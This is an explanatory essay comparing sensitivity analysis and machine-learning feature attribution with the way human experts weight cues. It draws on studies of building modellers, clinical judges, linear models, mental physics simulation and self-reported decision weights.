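# Weighting inputs by their influence on the output: sensitivity analysis, feature attribution and intuitive understanding

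## What is being compared when intuition is likened to weighting inputs?

Sensitivity analysis studies how changes or uncertainty in a system's inputs affect its output. It took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, as computing power became available, and hydrologists, engineers and economists use it to find out which of a model's many inputs they should focus on. Machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to make predictions, has a related practice called feature attribution, which divides the credit for a single output among the inputs or parts that produced it. If a bank's program turns down a loan, an attribution might assign most of the refusal to the applicant's income and a little to how long the applicant has lived at one address. Both methods give the analyst weights, which are numbers for how much each input, or each part of the system, counts towards the output.

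People who know a system well often seem to have a ranking of its inputs in mind already. An experienced cook who tastes a dull stew adds lemon rather than pepper. A mechanic listening to an engine ignores most of the sounds. Without doing any arithmetic, both can usually tell an apprentice what matters most, and their answer has the same form as the ranked list an attribution method produces. This similarity suggests the idea that understanding a system intuitively is largely a matter of having a feel for its weights.

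### Nurses and building modellers

Some of the best human evidence for this idea comes from a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, which Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. The nurses could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers then took them back through particular incidents and identified a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and led to a training programme for newcomers. So the nurses had been responding to real cues before they could describe them, and other people could learn to use those cues once they were written down.

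A few of the cues in this case were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on the adult list would have misinterpreted them. This complicates the comparison with weighting because it involves an interaction, in which the effect of one input (the cue) depends on the value of another (the patient's age). Kahneman and Klein also endorse Herbert Simon's definition of skilled intuition, which does not mention weighing. A cue gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer; intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Recognising a pattern might still involve weights, but that claim needs its own evidence.

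In a direct comparison, experts' weights matched calculated ones poorly. Imam, Coley and Walker (2017), in *The building performance gap*, asked 108 building modellers, people who use simulations to estimate how much energy a building will need, how important accurate values for 21 inputs were when modelling a real building. The inputs ranged from U-values, which measure how readily heat passes through a wall or window, to the hours when people occupy the rooms. They then ran a sensitivity analysis on a model of that building, changing one input in each simulation, and ranked the inputs by their effect on annual energy use. The modellers' ranking bore little relation to the calculated one. A quarter of the modellers appeared to do worse than somebody answering at random, and neither higher qualifications nor years of experience improved accuracy. The team's earlier conference paper, *Are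 modellers literate?* (2016), gives a rank correlation of 0.43, which is weak for professionals on a scale where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

In an article for the trade website PBC Today, Coley suggests that this is because thermal modellers rarely compare their predictions with the finished building, so they get little feedback. This explanation fits the two conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for skilled intuition, a regular environment and an adequate opportunity to learn its regularities. Buildings are regular enough, but the modellers seem to have lacked the opportunity to learn.

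The study's benchmark is limited because it covers one building and one set of changes, made one at a time. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that people learn the right weights through long experience. It also leaves open whether having the right weights would be enough for someone to understand the building.

### Inputs, parameters and where one looks

The two kinds of list are easier to compare if we treat a system as a function, which takes in some quantities and produces an output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) start from a user of such a function who asks "which features mattered, and by how much?" ("Feature" is the machine-learning word for an input.) Their method assigns one number to each input. For a stew or a sick infant, somebody first has to decide what counts as an input and as the output, and part of the expert's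 skill may lie in that choice.

An input can differ from case to case, as income differs between loan applicants, while a parameter is part of the system and stays fixed, like the learned strength of a connection in a neural network. Engineers often call those learned strengths "weights" too, which can be confusing because even a very strong connection has no influence on the results if the quantity passing through it is always zero. The boundary between inputs and parameters also depends on the analyst's purpose. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) treats anything an analyst can vary as an input, including a model's parameters. Using that broad definition, it argues that the methods for interpreting machine-learning models are a form of sensitivity analysis, which the machine-learning field partly reinvented without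 crediting the older work.

An input's weight also depends on the range of cases considered. A local measure describes the system near one case, with everything else held fixed, while a global measure describes it over the whole range of cases. Income might be the most important input across all of a bank's applicants but make no difference to a millionaire's application. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that a local analysis cannot capture a model's behaviour as a whole, and that specialists have not agreed on a single definition of a global one. Conversely, *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) notes that the standard global scores give little insight into single cases or the direction of an effect. It recommends using both families of methods, because they are used to answer different questions.

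### Response and credit

"How much does this input matter?" can mean two things even when the system is a plain sum. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with two investments, where the capital after ten years is

capital = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂.

An extra dollar in the second investment brings in ten dollars, and an extra dollar in the first brings in $1.05. Anyone wondering where to put new money should therefore care far more about the second. Now suppose that the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, of which the first investment supplied $105,000 and the second $10,000. The order has turned round. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, measure sensitivity, or how the output responds to change. The dollar amounts are an attribution.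 (Ancona and colleagues call the amounts "global", meaning only that they compare the case with a reference point. They still describe one investor.)

To divide credit, the analyst needs a baseline, a reference input to compare with the actual case. Here the baseline was an investor who put in nothing. If it is instead someone who put $90,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second, the difference to explain is $20,500, of which the first investment accounts for $10,500 and the second for $10,000. The first investment's large lead almost disappears, although the investments themselves have not changed. Sarpong and Commey find that every additive attribution method relies on such a reference, whether or not it is stated, and conclude that no method is free of assumptions.

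One list of numbers cannot both measure the output's sensitivity to each input and divide credit for the output among the inputs. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves this. Where the function is linear, its slopes are the same everywhere, so a pure measure of sensitivity stays constant. Shares of credit must add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value, and that difference changes as the inputs change, so constant scores cannot keep adding up to it.

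This matters for the analogy because people don't distinguish the two in everyday talk. A cook who calls salt the most important thing in a broth may mean that another pinch would change the taste a great deal, or that most of the taste comes from the salt already in it. We need to know which the cook means before we can say which calculated list the cook's opinion should match.

### A machine with three dials

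A toy system shows a deeper difficulty. Picture a machine with three dials, a, b and c, each of which turns anywhere from −1 to 1, and a display that shows

y = a + b · c.

Turning dial a up by 0.1 raises the display by 0.1, wherever the other dials stand. The effect of b depends on c. Turning b from one end to the other does nothing when c is 0, raises the display by 1 when c is 0.5, raises it by 2 when c is 1, and lowers it by 2 when c is −1. How much b matters therefore has no answer until c is set. Averaging over all the settings of c makes b appear to do nothing, because the rises and falls cancel. Ignoring the signs avoids this, but then the average doesn't show whether b raises or lowers the display.

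Students faced a similar problem in 2012, when the international school assessment PISA included a task called Climate Control. *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data* (Han, He and von Davier, 2019) analysed the log files of their actions. As *Statistical Analysis of Complex Problem-Solving Process Data* describes the task, the student moves three sliders, watches how temperature and humidity change, and then draws lines to show which slider affects which variable. The natural strategy is to vary one thing at a time, which is also the simplest form of sensitivity analysis and the one Imam and colleagues used on their building. *Investigating the Predictive Performance of Process Data and Result Data* found that students who used this strategy did markedly better on the task and on problem solving overall.

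The procedure can fail on the dial machine. If all three dials start at 0, turning a moves the display. Turning b alone does nothing because c is at 0, and turning c alone does nothing because b is at 0. A careful student would conclude that only a is connected to anything, because the procedure never moves b and c together, which is the only way they can affect the display from this starting point.

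### Four things to know about a system

A person who "knows" the dial machine might know any of at least four things: which inputs matter most, how strongly and in which direction each input moves the output, what would happen under a change they haven't seen, and how the machine produces its output. Philosophers disagree about which of these are necessary for understanding. A list of weights should be judged by how many of them it supplies.

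A bare ranking shows only which inputs matter most. That still helps people decide which inputs to measure carefully and which they can safely leave alone, and the building modellers turned out to lack this kind of knowledge. Predicting an output also requires knowing the direction and strength of each input's effect. In *CoAX* (2026), a study of how people predict an AI system's decisions, some participants did roughly what the analogy suggests. When shown no importance scores, they estimated how important each attribute was and which way it pushed the decision, then added up the results in their heads. Other participants learned patterns in the importance scores and ignored the attributes' values. *CoAX* calls that strategy flawed because an attribute's importance also depends on its value.

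Answering what-if questions, about what the output would be if a stated input or part were changed, requires still more. Kahneman and Klein report that fire commanders usually think of a single course of action and imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work in the building before them. They modify it if it has a flaw, and turn to another only if that fails. Weights can sometimes support this sort of reasoning. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants had to find a change that would flip an AI system's decision. Some worked out how far the total score had to move, picked the attribute with the largest factor, and divided. One needed to shift the total by 290 with a factor of 90 for height, and arrived at a change of "3 point something". That arithmetic is sound as long as the factor stays at 90 for all values of height and the other attributes. On the dial machine, the same reasoning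 would fail once c was changed. A person who had learned with c at 1 that raising b raises the display would predict the wrong direction with c at −1.

People can control a system without knowing how it produces its output. In Berry and Broadbent's sugar factory task, as described in *Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions*, participants set the number of workers in a simulated factory and aim to produce 9,000 tons of sugar. They are not told that output depends on the workforce, the previous round's production and a small random error. Experimenters score control by how often production lands within 1,000 tons of the target, and use separate questions to test what participants know. *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* reports that people learned to control the factory without explicitly knowing its rules,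 but adds that some researchers doubt whether such implicit learning exists.

Knowing the mechanism is useful because it carries over to new cases. *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* illustrates this with a maze in which a chain of walls runs from side to side with a single gap. Someone who has found the chain knows that any shortest path from one side of the chain to the other must pass through the gap. Finding the chain may not be worth the effort for a maze that one will solve only once, but it makes every later route easier to find.

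Anybody who has the formula y = a + b · c can work out how much each of its three inputs influences the output. With a large simulation, this is true only in principle. The software contains the equations of a building model, yet 108 people who regularly worked with such models could not correctly rank 21 inputs by their influence, which had to be found by running the simulations.

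## Does human intuition work by weighting cues?

The building modellers in Imam and colleagues' study had to state which inputs mattered. Psychologists can also infer how much an input counts for a person from that person's judgements. They show the person, called the judge, a set of cases. Each case consists of the same few numbers, called cues, such as a patient's test scores. The judge gives a verdict on every case, and the psychologists then run a regression, which finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to the verdicts. This procedure is called policy capturing because the fitted weights represent the judge's unstated policy.

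The idea goes back to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later Vice President of the United States, suggested using it to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind" (Dawes, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, 1979). Kenneth Hammond brought it into clinical psychology. In a study he published in 1955, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from the Rorschach inkblot test (Dhami and Mumpower, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, 2018). Hammond fitted a formula to each clinician's estimates for 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between the predicted and actual estimates was 0.85.

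In 1964 Hammond and two co-authors wrote that clinicians' inferences were nearly identical to regression "both in function and in content". This was a claim about how clinicians think, but the evidence showed only that a formula could predict their conclusions. In 1996 Hammond admitted that he had overemphasised regression as a model of how people organise information.

### Hoffman's relative weights

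Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, worked out how to state a judge's weights so that they can be compared with another judge's. Put the judgements J and the cues x₁ to xₖ on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Regression then gives the prediction

Ĵ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ,

where each β is the number of standard deviations by which the prediction moves when its cue moves by one and the other cues stay put. Write rᵢ for the correlation between cue i and the judgements, and R for the correlation between the prediction and the judgements, known as the multiple correlation.

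Regression picks the βs that make the squared errors as small as possible. This leaves errors that have no correlation with any cue, and therefore none with the prediction. It follows that the covariance of Ĵ and J equals the variance of Ĵ, which is R². The same covariance also equals β₁r₁ + … + βₖrₖ, because the covariance of each cue with J is simply rᵢ. So

R² = β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + … + βₖrₖ.

Dividing both sides by R² gives terms that add up to 1, and each term is a relative weight:

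wᵢ = βᵢrᵢ / R².

If a judge always follows the rule 3X + Y, and the two cues each have a variance of 1 and correlate 0.5, the judgments have a variance of 13. X contributes 9 of that, Y contributes 1, and the overlap between the cues contributes 3. Hoffman's formula credits half the overlap to each cue, so X gets 10.5/13, or 0.81, and Y gets 2.5/13, or 0.19. Hoffman wanted weights with an exact meaning as components of variance, and his weights have that meaning when the cues are uncorrelated. When the cues are correlated, the even split is a convention, because the overlap comes from both cues together.

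Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. The best weighted sum of this information correlated 0.948 with Judge 15's ratings and 0.829 with Judge 18's. Both judges rated the same people again several days later, and Hoffman put the reliability of their ratings at 0.876 and 0.836. Correcting for this inconsistency raises the correlations to 1.00 and 0.907. A weighted sum therefore accounts for practically everything systematic in Judge 15's ratings, but leaves about 18% of the systematic variance in Judge 18's unexplained, which could reflect a more complicated use of the information.

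Clinicians often believe that they read patterns in test scores rather than just adding them up. Hoffman examined one such clinician, Psychologist D, who rated people's sociability from eight scores on a personality test. In an interview, D said that some scores counted only in pairs, and only when both were very high or very low, and that scores near the average hardly counted. Hoffman turned this description into a formula by multiplying the paired scores together and making extreme scores count more, and used regression to set the weights. The formula's results correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.91.

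D was not necessarily just adding. Hoffman's formula was only one way of putting D's words into mathematics, and a poor translation could do worse than a simple sum even if D's description was right. Hoffman claimed only that the complicated formula had no demonstrable advantage, and pointed out that this was a sample of one.

### Same verdicts, different methods

Even a model that fits a judge's verdicts perfectly would not settle how the judge thinks. Suppose one judge adds two scores, X + Y. Another adds the squares of the scores to twice their product and takes the square root, √(X² + Y² + 2XY). If the scores are never negative, the two judges always reach the same answer, because the expression under the root equals (X + Y)². The second method includes a product, which looks like an interaction, but nobody could tell from the verdicts alone which judge used it.

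Hoffman called a model of a judge "paramorphic" if it reproduces the judgements but no one knows how well it matches the process behind them. He took the word from mineralogy, where calcite is called a paramorph of aragonite. Both minerals are calcium carbonate, so the same chemical formula describes both correctly, even though their crystals have different structures.

Hoffman's two recipes agree on every case. A weighted sum can also fit well while missing much of how the system works. If the three-dial machine, y = a + b · c, is treated as a judge and each dial is set at random between −1 and 1, the best weighted sum is a alone, because the effects of b and c each average out to zero. This sum correlates 0.87 with the display, higher than the uncorrected figure for Judge 18, yet it gives b and c a relative weight of zero. If each dial is instead set at random between 0 and 1, turning one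 up can no longer lower the display, and the best weighted sum, a + ½b + ½c minus a constant, correlates 0.97 with it. A researcher who saw that figure would have little reason to suspect that the machine multiplies b by c.

Dawes (1972) argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that one of the main reasons weighted sums do so well in psychology is that most of the cues people use point the same way whatever the other cues are. For example, a student with a higher test score is a better prospect at any level of motivation. Errors in measuring the cues also help, because they blur sharp thresholds until the best dividing line is nearly straight. We should therefore expect a linear model to fit the judgments of almost any sensible judge well, however that judge thinks.

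### Formulas that beat the judges they imitate

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula that imitates a clinician could be more accurate than the clinician. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Clinicians traditionally believed that this task depended on patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum should capture poorly. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each psychologist's judgements without using the true diagnoses, then compared the judgements and the formula's predictions with those diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' judgements correlated 0.28 with the true diagnoses and the formulas' predictions 0.31. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated for 86% of the psychologists. When Goldberg built the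 formulas from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

Goldberg explained the gain with an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²).

Here Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the true diagnoses, Rₛ how well another weighted sum predicts the judge's diagnoses, and G how closely the two sums agree. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it reflects any valid insight that a weighted sum doesn't capture. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first part of the equation is therefore about 0.24 and the second about 0.05. Replacing the psychologist with the weighted sum that predicts their diagnoses loses the second part, but the sum always applies the same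 weights, so its Rₛ is 1 and its accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31.

So the psychologists knew a little that no weighted sum could capture, but they lost more accuracy by departing from their own policies. Much of that departure seems to have been random. Averaging the judgements of all 29, which cancels random error, gave an accuracy of 0.35, and a formula fitted to those averages did slightly worse, at 0.33.

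Dawes at first argued, in 1971, that the expert has good weights but applies them erratically, and that the formula recovers those weights. A research assistant then generated 10,000 formulas for each set of data, giving the cues weights of random size and keeping only the direction of each cue. Dawes wrote in the 1972 paper that he had been wrong. The figures below, which he published in 1979, are average correlations with the true outcome in five studies.

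| What people predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

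Random weights beat the experts' weights in three of the studies and fell slightly behind in two. Equal weights beat both in every study. In the ellipse study, the experimenters had calculated each ellipse's value from its size, eccentricity and greyness with the formula ij + jk + ik, which consists entirely of interactions. Adding the three cues with equal weights still gave a correlation of 0.97 with those values.

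The faculty ratings have become the best-known example. Oregon's psychology department had rated 111 of its graduate students, and Dawes tried to predict the ratings from the students' test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their former colleges. The sum of the three, equally weighted, had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings. The comparison was not quite even, because a change of rating scale left Dawes with usable committee ratings for only 23 students. The sample also included only admitted students, so the applicants whom the committee rated lowest were missing, which tends to lower the committee's correlation. The result is convincing mainly because the other studies had similar findings.

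Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing cues and at knowing whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, but bad at combining them. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored a set of features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined their feature scores did. Dawes made a similar point about chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than lesser experts but know which ones to consider. If Dawes is right, the neonatal nurses' skill lay mostly in noticing the right signs, and any formula would have depended on them for its inputs.

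### Why exact weights hardly matter

A short calculation shows why such crude weights do so well. Take two standardised cues that correlate 0.5. One judge weights them equally, X + Y, and another gives the first cue three times the weight of the second, 3X + Y. The covariance of their verdicts is 3 + 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 3) = 6, and the variances are 3 and 13. The correlation is therefore

6 / √(3 × 13) = 0.96.

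These judges disagree sharply about how much each cue matters, yet they rank people in almost the same order. If the cues are uncorrelated, the correlation between their judgments drops to 0.89. Dawes gives a more extreme example, also with uncorrelated cues. One judge doubles the weight of X, the other doubles the weight of Y, and their judgments still correlate at 0.80.

Getting a cue's direction wrong matters far more than getting the size of its weight wrong. X + Y and X − Y, for example, have a correlation of zero. Different weightings also agree less when the cues are negatively correlated. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the equal and three-to-one weightings correlate at only 0.76.

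A formula can therefore predict a judge's decisions well without identifying the judge's weights. With two cues, its predictions could correlate 0.96 with the judge's even if it gave one cue three times too much weight relative to the other. Researchers can still estimate a judge's weights, but they need many cases and cues that vary separately, and they have to assume that the judge adds up weighted cues. Dawes estimated that it takes 15 or 20 cases per cue before fitted weights predict better than equal ones. The same calculation applies to any weights that people might carry in their heads. Someone whose hunches usually come true has probably picked relevant cues and got their directions right, but could be far off about how much each one counts.

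### Running the scene in the mind

All these judges received their information as a short list of separate cues, the format that best suits a weighted sum. Somebody who glances at a stack of dishes and sees that it will topple has no such list. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people in this position run a rough simulation, much as a video game's physics engine does. On this account, people estimate where each object is, then apply simple rules of motion in short time steps until the objects come to rest. They repeat this a few times with slightly different starting positions and small nudges, to allow for what they can't see exactly, and base their answer on the results, such as the average number of objects that fell.

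To test this, Battaglia and colleagues showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks each and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether each tower would fall. The average ratings correlated 0.92 with the noisy simulation, but only 0.64 with a simulation that had no uncertainty about positions or forces. Much of the difference came from one tower that was so finely balanced that it would stand, although nearly every slightly shifted version of it would fall. People rated it among the least stable.

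The researchers also built a rival model that combined geometric cues such as the number, position and height of the blocks. It predicted people's answers less well than the simulation in every experiment, including a follow-up in which all the towers had the same height, so height could not serve as a cue.

A correlation of 0.92 is no better than what Hoffman got from a weighted sum for Judge 15, and the warning about paramorphic models applies to simulations too. The stronger evidence is that one simulation, with most of its settings unchanged, also matched people's judgements on other questions. Ten new participants judged which way the towers would fall, and their average answer was within 45 degrees of the simulation's for 89% of the towers. When some blocks were ten times heavier than others, a simulation that took the masses into account correlated 0.80 with people's judgements of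 whether a tower would fall, against 0.63 for one that ignored them. In the last experiment, people imagined a table of red and yellow blocks being bumped and judged which colour was more likely to fall off. Some of the tables had obstacles along the edges. The simulation's correlation with people's judgements was 0.89, and it dropped to 0.68 when the simulation left out the obstacles.

A fixed set of weights would work poorly for this series, because the effect of a block's mass depends on where the block sits, just as the effect of dial b depends on dial c, and each new question would need new weights. A simulation handles both problems without storing any weights. A regression on the answers could still give weights for height or mass, but these would summarise what the simulation does over one set of towers.

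### Evidence against simulation, and the replies

Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues challenged the simulation account by finding a physical version of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Counting simulated outcomes could not produce this error, because two events can't both happen in more runs than one of them does. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, replied that people simulate only the parts of a scene they consider relevant. If different questions make different parts relevant, their answers can come from different sets of runs and so contradict each other.

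Partial simulation would also fit the limits on how much people can imagine at once. Balaban and Ullman reported in 2024 that people can follow only one moving object at a time in imagination, which makes it hard to see how they could simulate ten blocks tumbling together. Battaglia and colleagues had earlier estimated, from the variability of people's answers, that each judgement drew on only three to seven simulation runs. They also found signs that people fall back on simpler rules when a simulation would take too much time and precision.

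Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) offered a more direct challenge in *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability*. They showed adults and children aged five and six a tilted object at the edge of a table and asked whether it would fall onto the table or to the ground. Adults seemed to rely on the object's centroid, the point around which its mass balances. Both adults and children treated objects with the same centroid but different heights alike. Adults, but not children, distinguished between objects with the same height but different centroids. A program that learned only from the tilt angle and the centroid's position, without simulation, showed much the same pattern.

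This is good evidence that one well-chosen cue can be enough for a simple scene. It is weaker evidence against simulation, since whether a simulated object fell would also depend on where its centroid lay. The program also put the tipping point at too large a tilt, whereas people expected the objects to fall at smaller tilts than they really would.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, found signs of both methods within a single task. Participants looked at a picture of an upright cup containing marbles and estimated how far it would have to tilt before a marble fell out. The 54 versions differed in the shape of the cup, the shape and size of the marbles, and how full the cup was. The 42 people included in the analysis overestimated small angles by about 8 degrees on average and underestimated angles beyond roughly 65 degrees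 by about 10.

A noisy simulation matched people's answers well at smaller angles (correlation 0.89), but no adjustment made it produce their low guesses at larger angles. There, a weighted sum of the four cues matched well (0.84), with the fullness of the cup weighted most heavily. Li and colleagues had fitted the weights to the true angles, not to people's guesses, so fitting alone doesn't explain the match. Their explanation is that people switch to cues because a long tilt takes too long to imagine. A combined model that switches at about 68 degrees had a correlation of 0.83 with the answers across all the versions, compared with 0.77 for the simulation alone and 0.73 for the weighted sum alone. But the researchers chose the switching point using the same data on which they scored the model, so the model still needs to be tested on new cases.

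Other work has moved towards a mixture of simulation and rules. Sosa, Gershman and Ullman (2022), in *Combining mental simulation and abstract reasoning explains people's reaction time*, used both to explain how long people take to make a physical prediction. *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics* argues that people need simulation as well as rules such as "objects fall straight down when dropped". *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (2026) starts from the premise that people simulate but settle parts of a problem by rule where that saves effort.

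Researchers still disagree about how much people's intuitions about physics rely on mental simulation. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) defends the simulation theory by pointing out that people's errors don't rule it out, since any simulation in the mind would use shortcuts, as game engines do when they treat a detailed object as a rough block to calculate collisions. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless its defenders specify the shortcuts before they see the errors. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, a study of monkeys' brains, describes the debate as open and cites experiments in which people relied on a quick, inflexible mapping from what they saw to what they did. Finding a part of the mind that specialises in physics wouldn't settle the debate either. *A dedicated mental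 resource for intuitive physics* reports evidence for one and notes that it could work by simulation or by a set of general rules.

Nobody yet knows how people choose between the methods. Li and colleagues suggest using eye-tracking, or asking people to think aloud, to find out whether people start imagining the tilting cup and then give up, or decide in advance that imagining it would take too long. If they decide in advance, they would have to judge from how the scene looks, so even the choice to simulate would depend on cues.

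## Do people and language models know their own weights?

Goldberg's clinicians didn't have to say how much weight they gave each test score, because a regression could estimate it from their diagnoses. An influential line of research suggests that people often can't state the weights behind their own decisions. If an intuitive grasp of a system is a feel for its weights, we might have expected them to be able to state at least these.

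### Reasons that sound right

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes that produce their judgements. In one of their studies, passers-by in a shop inspected four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

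Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgement by picking a cause that seems plausible in general, without recalling how they actually reached it. Someone who says that a party was fun because of the guests may be giving the usual reason people enjoy parties. Such an answer can be correct, but an outsider could have guessed it.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this with the file of a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Readers rated her on four qualities and then said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings. The figures below are correlations.

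| Quality | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about what had shaped their ratings of her intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, at 0.98. On the other qualities, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

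The experiment could not show whether any individual reader was right. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so the researchers had to measure a fact's effect by comparing the average ratings of different groups. A reader who said the spilled coffee had put her off might have been right about herself even if the spill made no difference on average. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports.

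### Stated and fitted weights

Policy capturing can test individuals, because each judge makes enough judgements for a regression to estimate that judge's own weights. Psychologists therefore began asking judges how heavily they had weighted each cue and comparing the answers with the regression weights. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, summarise the findings as showing that judges have real but partial insight into their own weights. They point out that a poor match may mean that the judge lacks insight or applies the weights inconsistently, or that the researcher measured different cues from those the judge had in mind.

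*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the studies of the 1970s and 1980s assumed everyone adds up weighted attributes. People often take shortcuts instead. Some choose by a single attribute, and some give equal weight to every attribute they care about. Others notice only which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. A person who does this treats an extra 50 square feet the same as an extra 1,000, so a formula that multiplies floor area by a weight will describe their choices badly, and its weights will be a poor standard for checking what they say about how they chose.

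Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, tried to improve on the early studies with a method they call Knowledge of Weights. In their first study, 239 people saw 14 sets of three imaginary homes and chose one home from each set. The homes varied on six attributes, such as commuting time, size and mortgage, and each attribute had five levels. A statistical model estimated the value U that each person placed on every level, and used the whole sample's choices to steady the estimates for individuals. The weight of attribute j is the gap between the person's most and least valued levels, as a percentage of the gaps for all six attributes added together:

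weightⱼ = 100 × (max Uⱼ − min Uⱼ) / Σᵢ (max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ).

This formula doesn't assume that more is always better, so it can handle somebody who wants a medium-sized house.

Participants also divided 100% among the attributes to show how much each had counted. These stated weights correlated with the fitted ones at an average of 0.54 across the attributes, and 0.53 when the same people repeated the exercise a day or two later. These correlations are modest, probably in part because the fitted weights were unstable. Their correlation from one session to the next averaged 0.47, compared with 0.76 for the stated weights. Cash and Oppenheimer attribute much of this instability to people applying their preferences inconsistently, as Goldberg's clinicians did. The standard correction for unreliability in both measures would raise 0.54 to about 0.90, but this is probably too high, since people who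 fail to act on their priorities may not know them very well.

Stated weights also predicted choices nearly as well as fitted ones. Fitted weights from one session predicted the chosen home in about 83% of the other session's choices, compared with about 81% for stated weights and 33% for guessing. But in both cases, the fitted model supplied the order in which each person preferred an attribute's levels. People's statements supplied only the sizes of the weights, which Dawes had found make little difference to predictions.

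### A hundred choices

Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. In two of these three, the options were imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third, they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they chose. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not warn them that they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered and said whether they had used each of the three shortcuts.

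The full weighted sum and the possible combinations of shortcuts make six methods of choosing. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices and penalized methods flexible enough to fit almost anything. They tested this procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they already knew. It recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for at least 80% of the simulated choosers. Only 40% of the real participants appeared to use the full weighted sum, which earlier researchers had assumed everyone used.

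| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Participants who identified their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row matters because anyone who chose by a single attribute and could name it scored a perfect 1. About half the participants in the home studies chose this way, but only 15% did in the film study. Leaving them out lowers the correlations only slightly. The correlations also remain fairly high (0.71, 0.80 and 0.42) when the comparison covers only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, so people were not just reporting which attributes they had ignored.

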